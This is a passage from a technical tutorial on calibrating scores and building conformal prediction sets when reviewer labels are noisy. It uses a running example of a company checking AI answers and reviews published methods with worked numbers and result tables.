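If specialists with more time supply correct labels for a small random sample of answers, the company can keep the score it learned from the reviewer's marks and fit a function that predicts the trusted labels from that score. Isotonic regression allows any non-decreasing function, while temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T. With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), by T, so a T below 1 moves every score away from one half and a T above 1 moves every score towards it.

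If the noise is order-preserving, η is an increasing function of η̃, and isotonic regression recovers that function given enough trusted labels. For the reviewer whose errors peak near one half, it would correct the noisy posterior for practical advice from 0.604 to 0.70. Temperature scaling would not fully recover η, because no single T corrects all four kinds of answer. The best-fitting T, about 0.77, gives 0.63 for practical advice.

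The original reviewer's noise is not order-preserving. The noisy posterior is 0.54 for practical advice and 0.547 for proofs, and a learned score is rarely accurate enough to distinguish them. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, 83.5% of the answers with trusted labels and a score of about 0.54 are acceptable, so recalibration gives both kinds a probability of 0.835. The true probabilities are 0.70 for practical advice and 0.97 for proofs.

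With exact scores, isotonic regression could separate proofs from practical advice, but only because proofs happen to score slightly higher. It would then assign 0.96 to both proofs and factual answers. If the reviewer's flip rate on proofs were 46%, proofs would score slightly lower than practical advice. A non-decreasing function couldn't then give proofs the higher value, so the best fit would again be 0.835 for both.

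### Calibration and the posterior

The recalibrated score is perfectly calibrated, since 83.5% of the answers that receive 0.835 are acceptable. It is still wrong by 13.5 points for both kinds of answer. For any score s, recalibration with unlimited trusted labels gives

P(Y = 1 | s) = E[η(X) | s],

the average of η over all inputs with that score. This equals η(x) only if every input with the same score has the same η.

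Recalibration still reduces harm. If releasing a flawed answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a good one, the company would now release factual answers instead of releasing nothing, which lowers the average harm per answer from 0.755 to 0.63. Knowing η would lower it to 0.455.

But recalibration also removes a safeguard against overconfidence. Under the assumptions of the one-half result, η̃ never overstates the probability of the better verdict. The recalibrated value of 0.835 does overstate it for practical advice, 30% of which is flawed. If a mistake is five times as bad as an expert review, Chow's rule would accept practical advice without review.

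### How many trusted labels?

To estimate a share p to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.05²

labels. For p = 0.835, that is about 210. The worst case is p = 0.5, which requires 385. The company needs this many for each group of scores that it wants to calibrate separately.

The 210 trusted labels used to establish the figure of 0.835 can also show that it averages two very different rates. About half of the labels would be for practical advice, where 70% of answers are acceptable, and half for proofs, where 97% are. The company would clearly see the difference if it sorted the labels by kind as well as by score.

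Sorting doesn't help with rare kinds of answers. Suppose 2% of the answers in this score group concern drug doses, and only 30% of those are acceptable. They lower the acceptable share of the whole group from 83.5% to 82.4%, a change well within the margin of error, and a random sample of 210 contains only about four of them. Measuring the acceptable share of dose answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 trusted labels. The company would have to label about 16,000 randomly chosen answers from the group to get that many, so it should select dose answers on purpose. It therefore has to decide in advance which rare kinds could do serious harm.

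### When the flip rates are known

If the company knew both flip rates at every input, it could calculate η without any trusted labels by inverting the formula for η̃, as Menon and colleagues show. On hard inputs, though, the inversion magnifies small errors. For proofs,

η = 1/2 + 0.047 / (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.97.

A company that took the flip rate to be 44% instead of 45% would estimate η at 0.89 and, with a cut-off of 0.9, wrongly withhold the proofs. Any error in η̃ also grows tenfold when the company calculates η from it. To estimate η to within 0.05, the company would need η̃ to within 0.005, which takes about 38,000 of the reviewer's marks. At most 385 trusted labels would give the same precision for η.

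Several methods assume that the flip rates depend only on the true label. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis, adapts temperature scaling to this case. The method groups images by the model's confidence and corrects the measured accuracy of each group. If a share ε of labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, a group with true accuracy A appears to have accuracy

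(1 − ε)A + (ε/(K − 1)) · (1 − A).

With nine classes and 20% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 72% against the noisy labels. The model then appears overconfident, so standard temperature scaling would lower its confidence too far. Penso's method first solves the formula for the true accuracy A, then chooses the temperature T. When the noise favours some wrong classes over others, the method uses the full confusion matrix in the same way.

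Penso tested this on medical images with 20% of the calibration labels replaced at random and the noise rate known. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on clean labels, measured over 15 equal-sized groups of test images with correct labels.

| Images | Before calibration | Standard method, noisy labels | Penso's method, noisy labels | Standard method, clean labels |
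|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.59% | 11.81% | 1.52% | 1.63% |
| Skin lesions | 3.51% | 18.75% | 3.04% | 1.98% |
| Colon tissue | 11.50% | 13.00% | 2.42% | 2.23% |

Ignoring the noise made calibration worse than leaving the model alone, while correcting for it worked almost as well as calibrating on clean labels. The correction was less reliable when Penso also trained the networks on noisy labels and estimated the confusion matrix from them. On chest X-rays with 5% wrong labels, the calibration gap was 12.8% with the estimated matrix, 4.29% with the true one, and 5.86% with the standard method. More than 60% of those images belong to a single class, "no finding", and Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the matrix when classes are so unbalanced.

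### Estimating flip rates from several reviewers

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate the flip rates from the reviewers' marks. They then replace each mark by a corrected label,

(mark − ρ0) / (1 − ρ1 − ρ0).

For the lenient reviewer, who approves 40% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of acceptable ones, ρ0 is 0.4 and the denominator is 0.5, so an approval counts as 1.2 and a rejection as −0.8. This reviewer approves 60% of replies to vague requests, so the corrected labels for those replies average 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is the true share of acceptable replies. Comparing these averages with a model's scores gives an estimate of the model's calibration error on clean labels.

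Hanada and Futami prove that two reviewers' marks are enough to determine the flip rates if the company also splits the answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group with different shares of acceptable answers. Suppose each reviewer approves a flawed answer with probability a and an acceptable one with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer approves a share q of a group, the share approved by both is q² + (q − a)(b − q).

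Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of the high-scoring group and 60% of the low-scoring one, and both approve 68% and 42%. Then

(0.8 − a)(b − 0.8) = 0.04 and (0.6 − a)(b − 0.6) = 0.06.

The only solutions are 0.4 and 0.9, in either order. If we assume that the reviewers approve acceptable answers more often than flawed ones, then a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, and the shares of acceptable answers in the two groups are 80% and 40%. With three or more informative reviewers, the company doesn't need the two groups.

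In tests on partly simulated data, Hanada and Futami's estimate of the calibration error stayed close to the value measured with correct labels. Recalibrating on uncorrected labels sometimes made calibration worse, as it did in Penso's experiments.

Both assumptions can fail in oversight. Reviewers who fall for the same convincing flaw agree more often than independent ones would, so the method would overestimate their reliability. The method also requires that error rates not vary with the score once the true label is fixed, but the original reviewer's rates do vary. Correcting all the marks with the overall error rates, 29.5% for acceptable answers and 26.4% for flawed ones, would put the acceptable share at 64% for proofs and 135% for factual answers. The company would notice a problem with the factual answers because a share can't exceed 100%, but the figure for proofs looks plausible.

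### Recalibrating without trusted labels or flip rates

In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fit isotonic regression to noisy labels, giving less weight to labels that contradict the model's own prediction. The method uses no trusted labels or flip rates. They tested it on nine small tabular datasets, training random forests and calibrating them on labels with 10% to 40% errors. Half of the tests used symmetric flips, and half flipped true 1s more often than true 0s. The table shows the expected calibration error on clean test labels.

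| Wrong labels | Before calibration | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

Averaged over all noise rates, LWCal's error was 0.113, compared with 0.057 for isotonic regression on clean labels. With asymmetric flips, LWCal did no better than ordinary isotonic regression (0.146 against 0.144).

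LWCal gives the same result for an error-free reviewer and an error-prone one if their marks are the same. It works well if most disagreements between model and label are labelling errors, but it makes the model overconfident if they reflect real overlap between the classes. For example, suppose every answer has a score of 0.8, exactly 80% of the answers are acceptable and every label is correct. The formula gives labels of 1 a weight of 0.5 and labels of 0 the minimum weight of 0.05, which raises the score to 0.98 even though 0.8 was already perfectly calibrated.

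### A known form for the clean posterior

If the company knows the exact function u that turns a score z into η, and label-independent flips depend only on z, Menon and colleagues give the flip rate as

ρ(z) = (η̃(z) − u(z)) / (1 − 2u(z))

wherever u(z) is not one half. The function has to be exactly right. If u is the standard logistic function, an answer with z = 1 is acceptable with probability 0.73, and a noisy posterior of 0.60 implies a flip rate of 28%. If the true curve is twice as steep, the probability is 0.88 and the flip rate is 37%. The marks fit both, so knowing that the curve is logistic without knowing its slope is not enough.

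### Confidence reported with each label

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, suppose that each noisy label comes with the probability that it is correct. With two classes, write r1(x) for this probability when the reviewer approves an answer and r0(x) when the reviewer rejects it. Then

η = η̃ · r1 + (1 − η̃) · (1 − r0),

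because an acceptable answer has either a correct approval or a mistaken rejection. For practical advice, 78% of approvals and 39% of rejections are correct, which gives 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61 = 0.70. This requires no assumption about how the flip rates vary. The company does need both probabilities, even when flips are label-independent. If it knew only that 78% of approvals were correct, η could be 0.70 with a flip rate of 40% or 0.60 with a flip rate of 30%.

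Human reviewers are unlikely to supply such numbers for the hardest answers. The reviewer's rejections are correct only 4% of the time because nearly all proofs are sound. A reviewer who knew this would have approved the proofs instead. Accurate confidence therefore requires knowledge that the reviewer's verdicts don't reflect.

With more than two classes and one label per image, Berthon and colleagues also need to assume that the wrong class given to a mislabeled image depends only on the image's true class, and that the company has some images whose true class is certain. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each image's error rates from its confidence score and training a classifier with a loss corrected for those rates.

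They tested the method on Clothing1M, a million shopping images with automatic labels. To get confidence scores, they trained a classifier on images with curated labels, calibrated it on others and recorded the probability it gave to each noisy label. The method reached 73.35% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for the best of four alternatives. The use of curated labels to produce the confidence scores may explain part of the gain. The experiment measured accuracy rather than calibration.

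### Trust functions

Since then, Uzunoğlu and colleagues have applied a similar idea to language models. They compute trust scores with a trust function, a small neural network that takes a weak model's internal activations at the last word or word fragment of its answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. They train it on questions of the same type whose answers are known. The method requires no assumption about flip rates, but it does assume that the link between activations and correctness carries over to the new questions.

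Activations can contain much more information than a single confidence score, so a trust function that reads them could in principle separate two kinds of answer that the score cannot distinguish. On knowledge questions from datasets not used in training, the trust function had an expected calibration error of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.92. Calibration was worse in mathematics, with an error of 0.11 on OMNI-MATH. The trust function's scores also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

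Good selection can make up for a very weak teacher. The teacher Qwen3-1.7B solves only about 4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The trust function selected some of the teacher's answers to another set of problems, and Qwen3-4B was trained on them. Qwen3-4B achieved 92.5% of the improvement that correct answers would have given, compared with 72.5% when the answers were selected at random.

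For a company that needs a guarantee, Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a small set of trusted labels from the new questions. Among the n of these with trust above a threshold, let r be the share of wrong answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. They choose the lowest threshold at which this bound is no more than 10%. In their test, that kept 16.1% of the weak model's answers, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. At 95% confidence, such a bound takes at least 150 trusted labels above the threshold even if none of the answers is wrong, and about 600 if 5% are. It holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same labels weakens it unless the company corrects for the number it tried.

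## Can conformal prediction give guarantees when the calibration labels are noisy?

Recalibration needs trusted labels or assumptions about the flip rates to turn a score into a probability. Conformal prediction has a more modest aim. It gives each input a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however poor the underlying model is. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the true label. In the running example, the set for an answer can contain "acceptable", "flawed" or both, and the company could send answers whose set contains both to an expert.

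### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used to train the model. Let α be the share of misses the company will tolerate.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y looks implausible for input x. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its own label.
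3. Take as the threshold the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k exceeds n, include every label.
4. For a new input, return all labels whose score is at most the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

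The argument needs nothing from the model, but it does need the calibration labels and the new label to be of the same kind. If the calibration labels are the reviewer's marks, the guarantee is

P(Ỹ is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

so it concerns the mark that the reviewer would give to the new answer, and not whether the answer is acceptable.

If the company aims for 80% coverage, has unlimited marks and uses a model that outputs the noisy posterior η̃ exactly, the threshold is 0.547.

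| Kind of answer | η̃ | Set | Noisy coverage | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.86 | {acceptable} | 86% | 95% |
| B: practical advice | 0.54 | both | 100% | 100% |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.44 | {flawed} | 56% | 60% |
| D: long technical proofs | 0.547 | both | 100% | 100% |
| All four, equally common | | | 85.5% | 88.75% |

Noisy coverage exceeds 80% because all answers of one kind share the same scores, which makes coverage rise in jumps. Clean coverage is even higher. With correct calibration labels and the same model, the threshold would be 0.46, every set would contain one label, and coverage would be 80.5%.

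### When noisy calibration is safe for the clean label

With two classes and label-independent flips, we can calculate the gap between the two kinds of coverage. A set with both labels always covers and an empty set never does, whichever label we use, so only sets with one label matter. Let q(x) be the clean probability of the label in such a set. That label matches the clean label with probability q and the reviewer's mark with probability (1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q). Subtracting gives

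q − [(1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q)] = ρ(2q − 1).

Clean coverage minus noisy coverage is therefore the average of ρ(x)(2q(x) − 1) over all inputs, counting zero wherever the set doesn't contain exactly one label. In the table, factual answers contribute 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and vague requests contribute 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Averaging over the four kinds gives 3.25 points, the difference between clean coverage of 88.75% and noisy coverage of 85.5%.

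An input's contribution is positive when q exceeds one half, meaning the set contains the Bayes classifier's answer. If the model outputs η̃ exactly and every flip rate is below one half, a one-label set always contains that answer, because the label with the higher noisy posterior is added first. Clean coverage is then at least as high as noisy coverage, so it meets the target.

When a one-label set contradicts the Bayes classifier, clean coverage is lower than noisy coverage. Suppose a badly trained model gave proofs the set {flawed} and left the other sets in the table unchanged. The reviewer rejects 45.3% of proofs, so noisy coverage would be 71.8%, which meets a 70% target. But only 3% of proofs are flawed, so clean coverage would be 64.5%.

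Flips that depend on the true label can cause the same problem even with a perfect model of the marks. For the set {acceptable}, the gap becomes ρ1η − ρ0(1 − η). The lenient reviewer, who approves 40% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of acceptable ones, approves most answers of every kind. If all four sets were {acceptable}, they would cover 77.75% of this reviewer's marks but only 75.5% of the true labels.

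### A condition on the scores

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, give a condition that works for any number of classes. Calibrating on noisy labels is safe if, for every threshold t,

P(s(X, Y) ≤ t) ≥ P(s(X, Ỹ) ≤ t).

The left side is the clean coverage of sets with threshold t, and the right side is their noisy coverage. For two classes and label-independent flips, the condition therefore holds exactly when the average of ρ(2q − 1) over one-label sets is nonnegative at every threshold.

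They prove that the condition holds for uniform noise, which replaces each label, with probability ε, by one drawn at random from all K classes. The proof uses a score that adds up the model's probabilities for the label and every label ranked above it, and requires only that the model rank the classes correctly for each input. A set of size m then contains the m most likely classes. Their combined clean probability P is at least m/K, so their combined probability under noise, (1 − ε)P + εm/K, can't be larger than P.

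Einbinder and colleagues also prove that no such result can hold for every score function. For any noise that changes labels, there is some score function for which prediction sets calibrated on the noisy labels cover less often than sets calibrated on clean ones. They consider such cases pathological and conclude that users can generally ignore the noise. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) is a longer version that extends the theory.

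Their main experiment with human errors used CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 human labels per image. They calibrated on a single annotator's label for each of 2,000 images, where about 5% of the labels were wrong, and tested on the majority vote for the other 8,000. With a target of 90%, coverage was about 93%. The test couldn't detect mistakes that most annotators share.

In simulations with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, uniform noise raised coverage to about 94%. Coverage fell when the noise relabelled the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that such mislabelling can happen in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. A reviewer who overlooks rare flaws would make the same kind of error.

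Raising the target coverage by the largest share of labels that could be wrong corrects for every kind of noise, including errors that vary with the input. Clean and noisy coverage can differ only on examples whose labels are wrong, so if at most 5% of labels are wrong, aiming for 95% guarantees 90%. Einbinder and colleagues derive a similar rule from a general theorem by Barber and colleagues, although their printed formula has the sign reversed and would lower the target. They doubt that the rule is useful, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate. It would not help the company, whose reviewer gets 28.75% of marks wrong, because guaranteeing 90% would require an impossible target of 118.75%.

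### Correcting for uniform noise

Safe sets can be much larger than necessary. Under uniform noise, a company that knows ε can correct for this without any clean labels. A share 1 − ε of the labels are untouched, and a random label falls in a set of size m with probability m/K. So

noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × (average set size)/K,

and solving for the unknown gives

clean coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × (average set size)/K) / (1 − ε).

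Suppose there are 10 classes, ε is 0.2, the average set contains 2 labels and the sets cover 82% of the noisy labels. Clean coverage is then (0.82 − 0.2 × 2/10)/0.8 = 0.975. A company aiming for 90% clean coverage could therefore shrink the sets, though it would think they were too small if it looked only at coverage of the noisy labels.

*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) uses this formula to compute the estimate at each candidate threshold, then chooses a threshold where the estimate equals the target. An earlier method by Penso and Goldberger (2024) instead estimated each example's noise-free score and then applied the standard procedure.

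The formula also shows whether uncorrected sets cover the true label too often or too rarely. Clean coverage exceeds noisy coverage when clean coverage is greater than the average set size divided by K. With ten classes and a target of 90%, uncorrected sets therefore cover too little only if they contain more than nine labels on average. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the change from too much coverage to too little happens at the same set size when the threshold is updated after every new label.

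An estimate from a finite calibration set can be too high by chance. Penso and colleagues therefore raise the target by a safety margin of

√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The true coverage then reaches the original target for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the calibration sets the company could have drawn. For 10,000 examples, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the margin is 3 percentage points, regardless of the number of classes.

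### Correcting for errors that depend on the true class

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) aims for coverage within each true class. For the company, 90% coverage of the flawed class would mean that at least 90% of flawed answers get a set that includes "flawed". This is closer to what an overseer wants than 90% coverage averaged over all answers, which a method can achieve while often missing flaws if they are rare.

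The standard way to get it is to set a separate threshold for each label k, using only the calibration examples with that label. Sesia and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, coverage within class k differs from the target by the average of

Δk(t) = P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Y = k) − P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Ỹ = k)

at the threshold the calibration produces, plus at most 1/(nk + 1) if there are no tied scores, where nk is the number of examples marked k. A positive Δk means that coverage is higher than intended. The theorem makes no assumption about the noise, so it applies even when errors vary with the input. But Δk contains the clean label, and the company can't compute it from the marks.

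To estimate Δk, Sesia and colleagues assume that the error rates depend only on the true class. The examples labeled k are then a mixture of the true classes in fixed proportions, and a company that knows those proportions can undo the mixing by inverting a matrix. A second version of the method needs only a confidence region for the entries of the inverted matrix. Both versions guarantee coverage within each class, on average over calibration sets, even if the classifier is poor. In their tests on CIFAR-10H, the corrected prediction sets were smaller than the standard ones and still reached 90% coverage.

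Penso and colleagues also extend their formula to a known matrix of error rates. They report that the extended formula gives the same threshold as the methods of Sesia and colleagues and of Clarkson and colleagues (2024), except for the safety margins. The margins in those two methods grow with the number of classes K, roughly as log K for Sesia and colleagues and √K for Clarkson and colleagues.

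To compare the methods, Penso and colleagues added uniform noise with ε = 0.2 to the calibration labels of four image datasets. They set a coverage target of 90% and gave each method the noise rate. The table shows the average number of labels in a prediction set, with coverage in brackets, for the score that adds up the probabilities of the higher-ranked labels.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Tiny ImageNet (200) | ImageNet (1,000) |
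|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1.1 (90.0%) | 6.5 (90.0%) | 14.9 (90.0%) | 16.6 (90.0%) |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 5.1 (99.9%) | 50.5 (99.8%) | 99.7 (99.7%) | 502.6 (99.9%) |
| Sesia and colleagues | 1.5 (96.0%) | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Clarkson and colleagues | 1.2 (93.7%) | 25.7 (98.7%) | 200 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Penso and colleagues | 1.3 (94.4%) | 9.0 (93.0%) | 22.6 (93.7%) | 20.9 (91.9%) |

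Without a correction, the sets contain about half of the classes. A fifth of the calibration labels are random, so even sets that always contain the true label must also contain half of the random ones to cover 90% of all the labels. On ImageNet, the method of Clarkson and colleagues needs a margin of 17.7 points, which raises its coverage target above 100%, so every set has to include all 1,000 classes.

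The margins were much larger than necessary. When Penso and colleagues left them out, coverage was between 89.4% and 90.1% on all four datasets, and the prediction sets were about as small as with clean labels. Their margin is independent of the number of classes only when the noise is uniform. They say that none of the known margins is effective for a general matrix of error rates.

### When the errors depend on the input

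All three corrections assume that, within each true class, the chance of a labeling error doesn't depend on the input. In the running example it does, so a correction based on overall error rates can be worse than no correction.

Suppose the company aims for 95% coverage with unlimited marks and the model that outputs η̃. Without a correction, only factual answers get a single label. Clean coverage is 98.75%, which meets the target but is higher than necessary.

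Now suppose the company has learned from an audit that 28.75% of marks are wrong overall. With two classes, this corresponds to uniform noise with ε = 0.575. The corrected method chooses the same four sets as in the example with a target of 80%, with one label for factual answers and vague requests and two for the others. Their noisy coverage is 85.5% and their average size is 1.5, so the estimated clean coverage is

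(0.855 − 0.575 × 1.5/2) / 0.425 = 99.7%.

The true figure is 88.75%, more than six points below the target. Using the reviewer's separate error rates for acceptable answers (29.5%) and flawed answers (26.4%) hardly helps, because the estimate is then 98.8% and the chosen sets are the same.

The correction fails because most of the reviewer's errors are on practical advice and proofs. The sets for those answers contain both labels, so errors there don't reduce noisy coverage. The formula applies the average flip rate to answers with one-label sets, but their true rates are only 10% and 20%, so it adds too much. If the errors had been concentrated on answers with correct one-label sets, the correction would have been too small and the sets would still have been cautious.

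Coverage within each class can fail in the same way. Suppose the company corrects for the overall error rates and wants 95% of flawed answers to have "flawed" in their set. It would include that label only for practical advice and vague requests. It would estimate that this covers 99.4% of flawed answers, but the true share is 91.8%.

Penso and colleagues mention the more general case of noise that depends on the input, but don't treat it. The assumption that it doesn't does hold when someone adds the noise on purpose. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to labels that people randomise themselves before sharing them. The company doesn't know its reviewer's noise rate, but in the privacy case the privacy setting fixes it. With ten classes and a setting of 4, for example, the procedure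 replaces 15.7% of labels with random ones.

### Scores on a scale

Some reviewers give a number, such as a grade from 0 to 100, instead of a verdict. Conformal prediction then returns an interval. A common score is the distance between the label and the model's prediction, divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, so that harder inputs get wider intervals.

Noise that spreads the labels out makes the intervals wider than necessary. When Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on photograph ratings averaged over 10 people, the intervals covered the average from about 200 people more often than intended. In simulations, however, coverage fell below the target when the noise pulled every label towards the overall mean. Graders who avoid extreme marks would have this effect, because their grades vary less than the true quality does. Coverage also fell when the noise shifted all labels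 upwards and the model had learned from labels with the same shift.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) correct for noise that spreads the labels out. They assume the noise has a known shape, such as a bell curve, and doesn't depend on the input given the true label. The distribution of noisy labels is then a blurred version of the distribution of true ones. Their method reverses the blurring, estimates the coverage of the true labels at each threshold, and lowers the threshold until the estimate reaches the target.

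They tested it on models that predict a person's age from a medical image. They trained the models on correct ages and added noise to the calibration labels. The noise had a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the true ages. The target was again 90%, and the table gives interval lengths in standard deviations of age.

| Calibration | Chest X-rays: coverage | Length | Hand scans: coverage | Length |
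|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 90.0% | 0.58 | 90.1% | 0.66 |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 96.1% | 0.95 | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Corrected, noise assumed to be 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.71 | 90.8% | 0.79 |
| Corrected, noise assumed to be 0.2 | 90.6% | 0.67 | 90.1% | 0.74 |
| Corrected, noise assumed to be 0.25 | 88.5% | 0.60 | 89.7% | 0.60 |

Assuming too much noise makes the intervals too short, but coverage fell only slightly in these tests. Cohen and colleagues also estimated the noise level from the model's most confident predictions, assuming that the true value is nearly certain for the easiest images. They estimated 0.205 and 0.314 when the true levels were 0.2 and 0.3, and coverage was within half a percentage point of 90%. Estimating the noise this way would be harder if a reviewer made more errors on difficult inputs, because the easiest inputs would then have less noise than the rest.

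### Average coverage and the hardest inputs

Even with perfect labels, split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose the company had clean calibration labels and a model that reported η exactly, and it set a coverage target of 90%. Vague requests would get both labels, and every other kind would get {acceptable}. Average coverage would be 90.5%, but coverage for practical advice would be only 70%.

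Noisy labels make this worse for answers that most reviewers get wrong. Suppose 5% of the company's answers are of a fifth kind. Only 3% of these are acceptable, but the reviewer approves 87.6% of them. With η̃ as the model's probability and a target of 90%, these answers get the set {acceptable}. Clean coverage is then 3% for the fifth kind, although it is still 94.0% over all answers.

The company could calibrate each kind separately, but each guarantee would still apply to the reviewer's marks. With a target of 80%, the fifth kind would keep the set {acceptable}, because that set covers 87.6% of its marks. With a target of 90%, every kind would get both labels, because the reviewer gives no kind the same mark at least 90% of the time. The sets would then always contain the true label, but the company would learn nothing from them.

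Labels from a model raise a similar difficulty, because a model's errors usually depend on the input. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to labels that were estimates of each patient's best treatment. They wanted a shortlist that contained at least one of the best treatments with a chosen probability. They say this is difficult to guarantee because errors in the estimated outcomes carry over into the labels, and they add controlled randomness to keep the shortlists from being overconfident.

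Calibrating on trusted labels avoids the problem. The original guarantee then holds for the clean label, with no assumption about the reviewer's errors, even if the model was trained only on the reviewer's marks. With 385 trusted labels and no tied scores, a target of 90% gives an average coverage between 90% and 90.3%. But the prediction sets can still be uninformative. If the model outputs η̃, proofs would still get both labels at this target, because its outputs don't reflect that proofs are safer than practical advice.

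To get a 90% guarantee for the fifth kind of answer, the company needs trusted labels for answers of that kind. Nine are enough, since (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, which makes the threshold the highest of the nine scores. If at least one of the nine answers is flawed, which is nearly certain, the threshold rises to 0.876 and the prediction set changes from {acceptable} to both labels. The company would then send these answers to an expert, but only if it already knew that this kind needed separate calibration.
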